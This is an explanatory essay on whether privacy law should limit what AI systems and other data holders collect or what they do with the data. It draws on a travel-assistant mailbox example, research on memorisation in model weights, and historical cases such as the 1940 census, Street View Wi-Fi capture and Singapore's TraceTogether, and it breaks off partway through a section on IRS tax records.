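# Regulating what AI systems acquire or what they do with it: safeguards for large data stores

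## What is the difference between regulating acquisition and regulating use?

AI systems hold large amounts of data about people. Companies train them on text and images from the web, users tell them things in conversation, and some systems can read a user's files and accounts. Two kinds of rule can help protect the people in that data. An acquisition rule, such as a ban on recording phone calls, limits what data a person, organisation or AI system may collect, buy, copy, open or keep. A use rule limits what the holder may do with data it already has, such as searching it, analysing it, basing a decision on it or disclosing it to someone else. For example, a law might let a hospital keep patient records but forbid it to show them to employers.

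*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barbera, 2025), a report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, includes an assistant for travel and schedule management among its three worked cases. Suppose a woman gives such an assistant access to her mailbox so that it can book her travel. The mailbox contains airline confirmations, but also bank statements, a message from a cancer clinic in another city confirming an appointment, and her sister's long account of a divorce.

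### The life of a piece of data

The assistant gets the clinic's message through collection, the deliberate gathering of data from its source, when it opens the mailbox and reads. The company that runs the assistant could also buy data about the same woman, such as a list of her past hotel stays, from a data broker, a firm that compiles and sells personal records. The assistant also takes in a good deal of data that nobody wanted, including the sister's message, because it sits in the same mailbox. This is incidental collection, the gathering of data about people who were not the target, and the sister never agreed to it.

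The next step is retention, in which the assistant keeps a copy of what it has read. A week later it runs a query, a search of the data for a chosen person or subject, such as "appointments in March". From the result it may draw the inference that the woman is probably ill, though no message states this. The 1973 HEW report on computer records, from the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, already counted as personal data anything that gives a clear basis for inferring something about a person, including the bare record of someone's presence in a place. A decision follows the inference. The assistant books a train for the evening before the appointment, or the company behind it decides to quote the woman a higher price for travel insurance. The last step is disclosure, when the assistant passes her details to a hotel, an airline or an insurer.

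An acquisition rule applies to collection, purchase, incidental collection and retention. A use rule applies to queries, inferences, decisions and disclosures. The two categories overlap when data passes between parties, because one party's disclosure is another party's acquisition. Similarly, when the assistant searches for and opens the clinic's message, the search is a use of stored data for the mail service, which has held the message for weeks, but opening it is an acquisition for the assistant, which has never seen it. The distinction is clear enough once one specifies whose data store is meant. A data store is any body of data that an AI system holds or can reach.

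A limit on retention belongs with acquisition, even though keeping data may look like a use of it. Like a limit on collection, it determines what is in the store, whereas a use rule governs what people do with the contents. Once the assistant has deleted the clinic's message and every copy of it, nobody at the company can search it, sell it or lose it to a thief. Bellovin (2018), a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes this point in *Comments of Prof. Steven M. Bellovin*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce: "Data that does not exist cannot be abused." But a retention limit takes effect only after the data has been held for some time. Thirty days is long enough to draw an inference from the message and sell it, and deleting the message does not delete the inference.

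### Where an AI system holds data

Whether anyone can check that a rule is being followed depends a good deal on where the data is stored. In the EDPB report, personal data appears at almost every stage of a system's life, from preparing training data through live use and monitoring to retirement, when failing to erase it leaves a lasting risk. The main stores differ in what an outsider with full access could do with them.

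| Data store | Inspect | Search | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set: the files a model learns from | Yes, though no one could read it all | Yes | Yes, but a model already trained on a file stays as it was |
| Weights: the numbers that make up the trained model | The numbers, yes; what they encode, mostly no | Only by testing what the model will produce | No reliable way to remove a single item |
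| Memory and search index: notes an assistant keeps between sessions, and copies of documents arranged for quick look-up | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a summary can outlive the message it came from |
| Logs: records of requests, answers and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the price of the evidence an auditor needs |
| Connected accounts: a mailbox, calendar or file store at another company | Yes, within the access the user granted | Yes | The user can delete messages or withdraw access; copies already taken remain |

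In the mailbox case, one message can sit in several of these places. After the woman deletes the clinic's email, a passage from it remains in the search index, a note ("appointment in March, prefers quiet hotels") remains in the memory, and the assistant's original request remains in the log. The Spanish data protection authority's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026) recommends measures to address this, including separate compartments for memory, strict retention periods and an option to switch stored memory off. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, a lawyers' summary of the guide, adds that access, correction and erasure rights can extend to an agent's memories and logs.

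Model weights are an unusual case. Training adjusts them so that the model gives a high probability to whatever comes next in its training text. For some passages, the adjustment goes so far that one continuation gets nearly all the probability, and the model will then reproduce the passage when given the opening words.

Researchers call this memorisation. It leaves nothing in the weights that resembles a file. Lemley and Cooper (2026) write in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that even a model's developers typically do not know which pieces of information it retains or where. They also quote the former head of Stability AI, who said in 2022 that the company had compressed a hundred terabytes of images into a file of two to four gigabytes, a reduction of at least 25,000 to one. A model that small must lose most of the detail, but some of the training data survives almost intact.

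In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books to find out how much of the text the models had memorised. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and at each step took a stretch of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. If that probability was at least 0.1%, they counted the passage as memorised. The probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply, so a model has to average about 87% per token to reach 0.1%, which almost never happens with text it has not memorised.

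Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some of them almost completely. The researchers got it to produce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the book's first few words.

To test whether the clinic's message is in a model's weights, an inspector must already have the message. Even then, a negative result is weak evidence that the message is absent because, as Lemley and Cooper point out, a company's filters can stop a product from returning text that the underlying model has memorised. A single email is probably much less likely to be memorised than a bestseller, which may occur in a training set many times. It is hard to be more certain than that, which is an argument for deciding what enters a training set before training starts.

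### The principles of 1973 and 1980

The two kinds of rule go back to the arrival of computer records. HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the 1973 report, came from a committee that had heard more than 100 witnesses. Its members concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. They proposed five principles of fair information practice:

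- No system of personal records may be secret.
- A person must be able to find out what a record contains and how the holder uses it.
- A person must be able to prevent information obtained for one purpose from serving another without consent.
- A person must be able to correct the record.
- The record keeper must make sure that the data is reliable for its intended use and take precautions against misuse.

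None of the five principles limits how much data anyone may collect. The third is almost purely a use rule, and the committee backed it with detailed safeguards, including a complete record of every access to the data and every use of it. On collection, the committee listed questions for anyone planning a new system, such as "How might the same purposes be accomplished without collecting these data?" It left these as advice because it doubted that general criteria for setting up such systems were feasible. The only safeguard close to an acquisition rule is a duty to remove out-of-date data from computer files, and even that allowed for archives. Bellovin calls the five principles the basis of all modern privacy regulation.

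Seven years later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, gave collection its own principle in its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980), which it describes as the first internationally agreed set of privacy principles. Under paragraph 7, there should be limits on the collection of personal data, and the data should be obtained by lawful and fair means. Under paragraph 9, the collector must specify its purposes no later than the time of collection, and later use must keep to those purposes or compatible ones. Paragraph 10 forbids disclosure or use for any other purpose, except with the person's consent or by authority of law. The OECD (2013) left paragraphs 9 and 10 unchanged when it revised the guidelines.

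Paragraph 7 is vague about what the limits should be. The experts who drafted it explained that they could not find any set of data that everyone regarded as sensitive, so they wrote only that there should be limits and left lawmakers to decide what they should be. Some European laws restricted the collection of certain kinds of data outright, such as data about race, religious beliefs and criminal records. American law reflected a different view, that no data is sensitive in itself and that context and use make it so (an idea close to the later theory of contextual integrity).

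The choice between regulating acquisition and regulating use depends largely on that disagreement. If the clinic's message is dangerous in itself, it makes sense to keep the assistant from acquiring it. If the message is harmless when a travel planner has it but harmful when an insurer does, a rule about what happens to it afterwards seems better.

### Purpose limitation as a hybrid

Paragraphs 9 and 10 together make up what lawyers now call purpose limitation, the principle that data collected for a stated purpose may not be used in ways incompatible with that purpose. The principle restricts use and is often treated as a use rule, but it also requires the collector to fix the permitted uses when acquiring the data.

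The stated purpose also limits how much the collector may take. According to the French data protection authority, CNIL, the purpose determines how data minimisation and storage limitation apply under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Data minimisation means the collector may take only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose, and storage limitation means it may keep the data only for as long as the purpose justifies. If the purpose recorded when the woman connects her mailbox is "to book travel", that determines what the assistant may read, how long it may keep it and what it may do with it later. A purpose as broad as "to improve our services" would set very few limits.

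Purpose limitation ties the holder to an earlier promise, whereas a legislature or a company can write an ordinary use rule at any time, even for data it has held for years. The OECD text allows new purposes if they are compatible with the old ones and the holder specifies them at each change. In the mailbox case, suppose the company collects messages to book trips and a year later analyses them to set insurance prices. The collection was proper, but the later analysis is a breach because it is judged against the purpose specified when the woman connected the account.

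### Two rules for one mailbox

An acquisition rule for the assistant might read: "The assistant may open only messages from travel companies that the user has approved, and must delete its copies thirty days after each trip." A use rule might read: "The assistant may open any message, but may use the contents only to plan, book and change the user's trips, and may give a travel company only the details that a booking requires."

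Under the acquisition rule, the assistant never learns about the appointment because the clinic is not a travel company, so it may well book the train for the wrong day. Somebody had to decide in advance which messages would matter, and got it wrong. Under the use rule, the assistant finds the appointment and books the right train, but it has also read the sister's message.

An inspector checking the acquisition rule would compare the approved list with the mail service's record of which messages the assistant opened, then search the memory, the index and the logs for anything from other senders or kept past its date. If the clinic's message turns up in the company's copies, the company has broken the rule, whatever it wanted the message for. The inspector could still miss a copy stored somewhere else. And if the company has trained a model on its users' mail, the inspector cannot clearly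 tell from the weights whether the model retains anything the rule forbids.

The use rule requires different evidence. The assistant was allowed to open the clinic's message, so finding it doesn't prove a breach. The inspector has to reconstruct which searches the assistant ran and for what task, what it inferred, what it sent out, and whether each booking needed those details. Some of this is a matter of judgement. Raising the traveller's insurance quote because she may be ill is not part of planning a trip, but choosing a refundable fare for that reason arguably is.

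Even a clear case can be hard to prove. The inspector may learn from the log that the assistant read the message on Monday and that the higher quote went out on Tuesday, but not whether one led to the other. Bellovin argued in 2018 that machine-learning systems provide no explanation of which item in a record produced a given answer, so no one can tell whether a particular item played a part. A partial solution is to run the system again without the clinic's message and see whether the quote changes. A language model's wording usually depends partly on chance, so the inspector would have to repeat the comparison many times on the same version of the system.

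All of that requires the complete record of access and use that the 1973 committee asked for. For an assistant with a mailbox, the record contains the assistant's searches, the passages it found and the messages it sent, so the clinic appointment ends up in the audit log as well. The company then needs a rule on how long to keep the log, which is an acquisition rule.

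## Why did some argue for regulating use instead of collection, and what did critics answer?

In the early 2010s a number of computer scientists, lawyers and technology executives decided that rules on acquiring data no longer worked, and that the law should focus on how holders use it. *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) is probably the fullest statement of their case. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advise the US president, wrote it for a review of big data that President Obama ordered in January 2014. Its working group included Craig Mundie of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Google.

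PCAST recommended that policy focus more on the "actual uses" of data and less on its collection and analysis. It defined actual uses as "specific events where something happens that can cause an adverse consequence or harm" to a person or a class of people, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "use." When the travel assistant searches the mailbox for March appointments and infers that its user is ill, PCAST would call both steps analysis, which it treated as separate from both collection and use. The first actual use in that example is the higher insurance quote.

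Mundie had argued for the same shift a few months earlier in *Privacy Pragmatism*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that PCAST cited with approval. In a 2013 talk that Time reported, he compared the worry about data to the early worry about credit cards. He said people had feared that banks could track their purchases, then decided that convenience and credit were worth it. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century*, by Fred Cate, Peter Cullen and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, proposed revising the OECD's 1980 principles to put less weight on collection and consent and more on use. Microsoft supported the proposal's launch.

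### The argument and its premises

Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Notice and consent do not work at the scale on which companies now collect data.
2. Nobody can tell, at the moment of collection, what a piece of data will be worth or what it will reveal.
3. Collection goes on everywhere, much of it through sensors, and a law could stop it only at great cost.
4. Data harms people only when somebody uses it.
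5. So the law should regulate uses and mostly leave collection, storage and analysis alone.

Notice and consent means showing people the terms and having them click to agree. In *Control use of data to protect privacy*, a 2015 article in *Science*, Landau cites an estimate that an average reader would need 244 hours, about six working weeks, to read the privacy policies of every website she visited in a year. PCAST called this a kind of market failure, in which the company offers complicated terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and the user spends a few seconds on them. Consent also doesn't protect people who never gave it, because if enough customers reveal something about themselves, a company can infer it about others who resemble them. Landau's example is the US retailer Target, which predicted a teenager's pregnancy by comparing her vitamin purchases with other customers' buying patterns.

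PCAST argued that nobody can judge data when it is collected, because a fact may emerge only when someone combines two unrelated data sets, and the algorithm that finds it may not exist yet. For example, researchers matched postcodes, birth dates and genders from profiles in the Personal Genome Project, a public research database, against voter rolls. They also searched documents attached to the profiles for names. Where a name was available to check against, they identified 84 to 97 percent of the profiles correctly.

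The same ignorance applies to benefits. Landau served on a National Academies committee that looked for software alternatives to the US government's bulk collection of phone records. The committee found none that would provide the same information, because investigators can examine a new suspect's past calls only if somebody collected the records at the time. It did not judge whether the programme should continue, but concluded that controlling use was the only way to protect privacy under bulk collection.

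PCAST distinguished data that someone creates for a computer, such as an email, from data that a sensor picks up from the physical world. A home alarm that responds to gestures may contain an ordinary phone camera, because that part is cheap and standard, so it records far more than gestures. PCAST did not think deleting the surplus afterwards would solve the problem, since copies spread and nobody can be sure of finding them all. It advised policymakers to assume that "data, once created, are permanent."

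The argument for regulating use instead of collection depends mostly on the premise that harm comes only from use. Wittes and Bennett (2014) defend a version of this premise in *Databuse and a Trusteeship Model of Consumer Protection*. They think "privacy" is too vague to guide policy, and replace it with databuse, the "malicious, reckless, negligent, or unjustified handling, collection, or use of a person's data" against that person's interests and without her knowing consent. They treat a company that takes data in return for a free service as something like a trustee, which must keep the data secure, be honest about what it does with it, and not use it against the user. If the company benefits and the user is no worse off, they see no reason for the law to step in. They reserve penalties for cases in which the company gains at the user's expense.

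Their evidence is how people behave. Shoppers let merchants track them for a small discount, and people who use free email accept advertising based on their messages. But the premise about consent is that hardly anyone reads the terms or understands what follows from them. If that is true, clicking "I agree" is poor evidence that people are content. Wittes and Bennett's trustee model also leaves out data brokers, because a broker has no direct relationship with the people in its files. The model has the same gap for training sets scraped from the web.

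Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, presented a newer version of the premise in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). Many privacy laws give extra protection to listed categories of sensitive data, such as health or religion. Solove argues that such lists cannot work because companies can infer the listed facts from ordinary data. He says the law should focus on use, harm and risk instead of the nature of the data. A rule based on risk can cover collection and storage, which PCAST's definition of use cannot, because a company that keeps ten years of location records exposes people to thieves before anyone has used the records.

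### How far the conclusion follows

Consent is a poor way to limit acquisition, but that alone does not favour use rules, because a legislature can ban a kind of collection, or limit how long a company keeps data, without relying on individual consent. PCAST answered that enforcing such limits would need "severe and economically damaging measures", because sensitive facts are mixed in with the data of ordinary commerce.

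PCAST allowed for exceptions. Limits on collection might work in plainly private settings, such as measuring someone's health, if people had a meaningful way to consent. Some material is so repugnant that possessing it is a crime. An observer can also, in principle, recognise what PCAST called over-collection, when a program gathers data unrelated to its stated purpose, as it happens. PCAST suggested making companies more strictly liable for harm from the data they hold, and expected that some would respond by holding less.

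Few people on either side wanted to regulate only collection or only use; they disagreed about which kind of rule should provide most of the protection. In *So Glad You Didn't Say That!*, Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, welcomed Mayer-Schönberger's assurance that he still wanted privacy anchored in the OECD principles, and noted that he had distanced himself from an earlier white paper. In *Comments of Alvaro Bedoya & David Vladeck* (2014), a submission to the US Department of Commerce, the two Georgetown law scholars call use limits "an indispensable backstop" and admit that the choice between the two approaches is something of a straw man.

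### Unforeseen harms

Bedoya and Vladeck argue that PCAST's point about ignorance undermines its case for regulating use. A use rule has to say which uses are harmful, and nobody can list them in time without foreseeing what data will reveal. They add that society is slow to recognise harm to unpopular groups. For example, the Census Bureau's help in locating Japanese Americans for internment came to light only in 2000.

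One way around this problem is to list the permitted uses and forbid all others. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the 1970 US law on credit records, does roughly that. Lenders, insurers and employers may obtain someone's credit report only for the purposes listed in the Act. A closed list guards against harms that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks unforeseen benefits, which were the reason for keeping so much data. PCAST preferred to allow any analysis and prohibit certain outcomes, but this leaves people unprotected from harmful outcomes that the law doesn't name. For instance, the US law against genetic discrimination covers only health insurance and employment. Landau notes that it doesn't protect a woman who tests positive for a dangerous BRCA mutation when she applies for life, disability or long-term care insurance.

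Ignorance about future uses of data supports regulating use rather than collection only if the unforeseen benefits are likely to outweigh the unforeseen harms. PCAST said it strongly believed this but did not show it to be true.

Bedoya and Vladeck also deny that collection is inevitable. A photograph does not identify anyone until a company has computed a faceprint, a numerical description of the face, and entered it in a database. Facebook did this to hundreds of millions of users without asking, and regulators in Ireland and Hamburg then made it delete the faceprints of its EU users. Google made faceprinting opt-in on its social network. A shop that wants to track customers by their phones' Wi-Fi signals has to buy equipment to do so, and Apple had just announced that its next operating system would block the technique. These examples seem to me a fair answer to the claim that a law could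 not stop collection. They answer the claim about sensors less well, since the camera still takes the photograph. But PCAST would class making a faceprint as analysis, so it would not restrict the one step that a regulator had reversed.

### Enforcement

Hoofnagle (2014), in *Comments on PCAST Report*, makes a more practical objection. Drawing on years of involvement in consumer privacy lawsuits, he writes that companies often have no access controls and cannot say which employees had access to customer data. They therefore cannot tell how anyone used the data, whereas the inspector in the mailbox case had a log.

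Hoofnagle's main exhibit is the FCRA, which Landau cites as a model because it controls access to credit information and does not control collection. He agrees that it brought more transparency and due process, and that it helped create a vigorous market for credit. But the credit agencies, he argues, remained unaccountable:

- In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued all three national agencies for not answering their phones. Experian and Trans Union had left more than a million calls unanswered.
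- A study with the FTC of almost 3,000 reports on 1,000 consumers found errors serious enough to affect credit scores in 26 percent of cases. For 5 percent of the participants, correcting the errors made credit cheaper.
- Equifax settled an FTC case over the sale of data on millions of people who were late with their mortgages. A buyer had passed the data on to firms that marketed products to people in financial distress. Equifax and its customers paid $1.6 million in total, which is less than a dollar per person.

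This evidence is somewhat mixed. Unanswered phones and wrong entries are failures of service and accuracy, which a company could commit while respecting every limit on use. Only the Equifax sale is a clear example of misuse, and the regulator did discover it, so the small penalty is perhaps more worrying.

One of the FCRA's clearest successes came from rules that worked as a limit on collection. Before 1970, credit investigators collected gossip about people's drinking, sexual orientation and unmarried partners. Hoofnagle points out that the FCRA helped to end this by requiring agencies to aim for maximum possible accuracy and to delete disputed items they could not verify. Gossip is hard to verify, so the agencies largely stopped gathering it.

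He sees a further loophole in PCAST's exemption for analysis. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) documents, alleged that the agency's employees passed around intercepted sexual pictures. The employees made no official decision based on the pictures, so it is unclear whether PCAST's definition would cover what they did. PCAST did suggest that the law might require audits, and perhaps a notice to the person affected, at the "moment of particularization", when an analysis first singles someone out. This would narrow the loophole only if the regulator could inspect the company's systems.

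### Who can change the rule

In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions* (2014), security technologist Bruce Schneier suspects that the whole campaign to remove collection limits was business lobbying. He guesses that companies fear collection rules more than use rules because they expect to loosen use rules gradually once they have the data. Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. In *Deregulating Collection* (2017), she likewise remarks that regulating use instead of collection "plays suspiciously well" with the dominant companies' business model.

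The involvement of Microsoft and Google makes the suspicion reasonable, but an argument can serve someone's interests and still be right. Schneier's point about loosening rules is better than his point about motive. Legislators can relax either kind of rule, but if they relax a limit on collection, the company still has to collect the data, which takes time and may attract attention. If they relax a limit on use, the change applies immediately to everything the company has gathered over the years, including data from people who have since left. If the rule is only the company's own privacy policy, the company can change it without legislators. PCAST itself complained that users typically get no useful notice when a policy changes for the worse.

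PCAST's remedy was to let people choose a privacy profile from an organisation they trusted, such as the American Civil Liberties Union or Consumer Reports, and to make companies comply with it. Companies would then have only partial control over the rules. *The Unintended Consequences of Privacy Paternalism* (Cavoukian, El Emam and Dix, 2014) argues that moving away from consent is paternalistic. The profiles partly answer this charge, because people would still have some choice. But a profile that covers uses would not let anyone keep their data out of the store.

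### Is holding the data already a harm?

The critics so far mostly accept that harm comes from use, but question whether rules on use can prevent it. Nissenbaum disputes that premise. She made her case in a 2016 lecture at Brown University on the mismatch between consumers' expectations and companies' practices (The Brown Daily Herald, *NYU professor questions big data collection*, 2016). Schneier (2016) summarises her reasoning in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*.

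The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in her affairs at will, even if they never use it. He calls this domination. The usual example is a slave whose master never gives a cruel order. The slave is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. Nissenbaum applies this theory to data. Anyone who holds a detailed record of a person's life can expose her, charge her more, refuse her things or put pressure on her. On this view, the holder dominates her as soon as it has the record, so a rule that lets it keep the record comes too late to prevent domination.

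I think the best reply came from a pseudonymous reader of Schneier's post, who noted that the government already has the physical ability to seize people and torture them. If ability were enough for domination, every citizen of every country would be dominated and the idea would be useless. It makes more sense to define domination as the legal authority to interfere arbitrarily, which a law on use can remove without restricting collection. Pettit could hardly object in principle, since in his theory power stops being domination when the people subject to it can effectively control it. Most patients do not feel dominated by a doctor who has their records, partly because a doctor who misuses them can lose the right to practise.

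The reply works only for use rules that bind the holder. A rule binds only if the holder cannot change it alone, someone outside can detect a breach, and the person affected can do something about it. A promise in a privacy policy meets none of these conditions and leaves the company in the position of the kind master. Hoofnagle's evidence that companies cannot trace access to their own data is also relevant, because a power that nobody can monitor is close to a power to act at will. A government that holds the store and also writes the rules for searching it is a harder case than a company under an independent regulator.

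This makes the argument weaker than Nissenbaum needs for a general defence of collection limits, but it still shifts the burden of proof to those who want to collect first and regulate use later. Before they build the data store, they should have to show that the use rule can be enforced.

Bedoya and Vladeck also challenge the premise, without relying on Pettit. They describe the discovery that iPhones were silently recording their owners' movements in an unencrypted file. The file never went to Apple or anyone else, so there was no harmful use, but people were still angry. They take this anger as a sign that "harm" does not capture everything people want from privacy, though it could also be seen as a mistake or as anxiety about a security risk.

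### Free speech

In the United States, both kinds of rule can be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Hoofnagle thinks this favours collection limits. Once a company has data, it can argue that a restriction on using it restricts speech. The government must then pass at least intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important public interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. He believes that collection limits would not face this defence. Trans Union argued that the FCRA's limits on selling data for marketing lists violated its rights, but it lost, and in 2002 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal. Challenges to use rules can succeed, however. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs.

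However, Hoofnagle is probably too confident about collection. People have to gather information before they can speak about it, and several US appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects filming the police in public. Another reader of Schneier's post worried that no one could draft a law that stops big companies from compiling lawfully obtained facts about people but still lets a grassroots group compile a politician's misdeeds. The powerful would have the better lawyers and the exemptions. That is a good reason to limit particular collection methods, such as wiretaps or hidden location tracking, or collection by large commercial holders, and to avoid a general ban on compiling facts about people.

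### What large models do to the premises

The case against relying on consent is stronger than it was when PCAST wrote in 2014, because companies have now trained language models on much of the public web. People whose names appear in a training set usually had no dealings with the developer and never saw any terms. The sister in the mailbox case is in the same position with the travel assistant.

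People also know less than before about what data will reveal, or at least their ignorance has greater consequences. PCAST expected some facts to stay hidden because finding them would cost more than it was worth. A language model can cheaply read a whole mailbox and connect a hotel booking, a clinic's address and a cancelled holiday. This strengthens PCAST's point that data is hard to judge when it is collected, and also Bedoya and Vladeck's point that harmful uses are hard to list in advance.

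The claim that nobody can control collection looks weaker for AI systems. Engineers choose the sources for a training set and filter them. Somebody connects a personal agent to a mailbox, with permissions that can be narrow or wide. A travel assistant that opens a letter about a divorce is engaged in what PCAST called over-collection, which PCAST agreed was recognisable when it happens. PCAST also doubted that limits on retention could be meaningfully defined or enforced, but the Spanish data protection authority now recommends them for agents' memories.

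Training AI models is hard to reconcile with the premise that only use does harm. PCAST's scheme would presumably class training as analysis, yet training can leave memorised text in the weights that nobody can reliably remove. PCAST reasoned that because data is permanent, the law should concentrate on use. The permanence of memorised text in weights is instead a reason to regulate what goes into training.

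Enforcement may be the one area where AI helps supporters of use rules. An employee may glance at a customer's file without leaving a trace, but an AI agent can keep a log like the one in the mailbox case. This would somewhat weaken Hoofnagle's complaint that firms cannot say who looked at what, at least for a model that runs on the company's own servers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on a private computer, possibly without a log.

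## What has happened to data that was collected for one purpose and kept?

Relying on a use rule means trusting it to hold for as long as the data exists, which may be decades. Five well-documented cases, from the 1940 US census to a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, illustrate how such rules can fail. In four, an organisation collected data for an ordinary purpose, and a government agency or a court later wanted it for another. In the fifth, Google's cars recorded data that the company said it had never wanted.

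### Census answers and Japanese Americans

In 1940, the US Census Bureau collected data on people's race and country of birth for statistical purposes. According to Anderson and Seltzer (2006), a 1929 census law made the answers confidential.

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US government set out to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast and confine them in camps. The Census Bureau helped by supplying counts of how many lived on each block. The counts did not breach the confidentiality rule because they named nobody, but Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the bureau from 1998 to 2001, told LAist that officials used them to learn which blocks to go to.

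The Census Bureau needed a change in the law before it could hand over names. It helped lobby for one, the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported, and in March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which gave other agencies access to census data for use in the war. In August 1943 the Secret Service, which was investigating reported threats against President Roosevelt, asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, DC. The bureau supplied names and addresses.

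The two researchers documented the block counts in 2000, and the bureau apologised for them that year. The bureau had no record of giving out names. Scientific American's *Confirmed* describes how the researchers instead found copies of the correspondence in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled such requests during the war. They announced this in 2007, 64 years after the disclosure. Fordham Now reported that they concluded the bureau had broken no law and asked it to disavow its earlier denials.

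Even the release of names was legal at the time, because Congress had lifted the protection less than four months after Pearl Harbor, when the people it covered most needed it.

### Home Wi-Fi and the Street View cars

Between May 2007 and May 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google Maps also recorded the Wi-Fi networks they passed. Google wanted each network's name and hardware address because phones can use known networks to find their location. But the cars also saved payload data, the content travelling over unencrypted networks. The In Compliance article *FCC proposes fines against Google for "noncompliance"* lists emails, text messages, passwords and browsing histories among this data.

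Google had made no specific promise about this content because its official position was that it was not collecting any. The closest legal limit was a section of the Communications Act that prohibits intercepting radio communications without authorization and then using or publishing them.

The capture came to light in 2010, after a German regulator asked to examine the cars' Wi-Fi data. Google said the project had reused an engineer's older code by mistake. MarTech's *FCC Clears Google Over Wifi Eavesdropping But Fines It $25,000* quotes the company as saying that the project's leaders "did not want, and had no intention of using, payload data".

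Two years later, the full report from the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), made this look less innocent. TechRadar's *FCC claims Google employees knew of Street View's data collection* quotes the finding that the engineer designed the software to collect data he "thought might prove useful for other Google services." He told two colleagues about it, one of them a senior manager, and other members of the team had access to his plan as early as 2007. The engineer therefore collected the data deliberately, and the most charitable reading is that the company did not intend him to.

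The FCC decided that collecting unencrypted traffic had not violated the Act, according to a summary by the lawyer Silverman. It fined Google $25,000 for failing to cooperate with the investigation. Google disputed the agency's account but paid the fine, according to *Google blasts FCC handling of 'Street View' probe* (2012).

The engineer acted on the same point PCAST makes, that nobody can tell in advance what data will be worth. A rule on how Google used the payload data would have done little, because the people responsible for applying it said they did not know the data existed. Anyone who had looked at the cars' disks during those three years could have found the data.

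### Singapore's contact-tracing records

TraceTogether was a phone app, and later also a small token, that used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. Singapore introduced it in 2020 so that health officials could find people exposed to Covid-19. That June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, assured the public that officials would use the data "purely for contact tracing. Period", according to Vulcan Post (2021).

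The government then made wider reopening depend on at least 70% of the population signing up. Singh (2021), the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that sign-ups reportedly reached that level on 21 December 2020, up from around 50% about two weeks earlier.

On 4 January 2021 a member of Parliament asked whether the police could obtain TraceTogether data. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan (2021) answered for the government that the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data, including this. The Code allows an officer to demand computer data that he considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation, according to Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* The programme changed its privacy statement the same day. The next day Balakrishnan disclosed that the police had already used the data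 once, in a murder investigation, and admitted that he had not considered the Code when he gave his assurance.

The government acknowledged its error within the week, in MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). In February Parliament passed a law restricting police use of the data to serious offences. People who had joined in December because they were told the data was "purely for contact tracing" now had a legally binding promise, but a weaker one. The opposition MP Giam, in *TraceTogether and police investigations*, pressed the minister on whether he still intended to delete the personal data after the pandemic. The government ended the programme in 2023 and said it had deleted the identifiable records, except those connected with the murder case.

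### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds the address of almost everyone who files a US tax return. These filers include many people without legal immigration status, who file with a number the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. Two laws from the 1970s limit what the IRS may do with this data.

The more general one is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed a year after the HEW committee's report and based largely on the report's principles. A federal agency may not disclose a person's record without written consent unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. The most flexible exception is for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. To create one, the agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal,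 and allows 30 days for comments. It does not need anyone else's approval, so the agency that wants to share data also decides, at least at first, whether the sharing is compatible with the original purpose.

Courts can overrule the agency, but only if someone finds the notice and sues. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court held that compatibility requires a concrete relationship between the purpose of collecting a record and the purpose of disclosing it.

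Congress went further with tax records. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information under President Nixon, it made tax data confidential by default in 1976, under section 6103 of the tax code. One exception allows disclosure for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, but the investigating agency must give the taxpayer's name and address in writing. Only officers "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the data, and they may use it only for that case.

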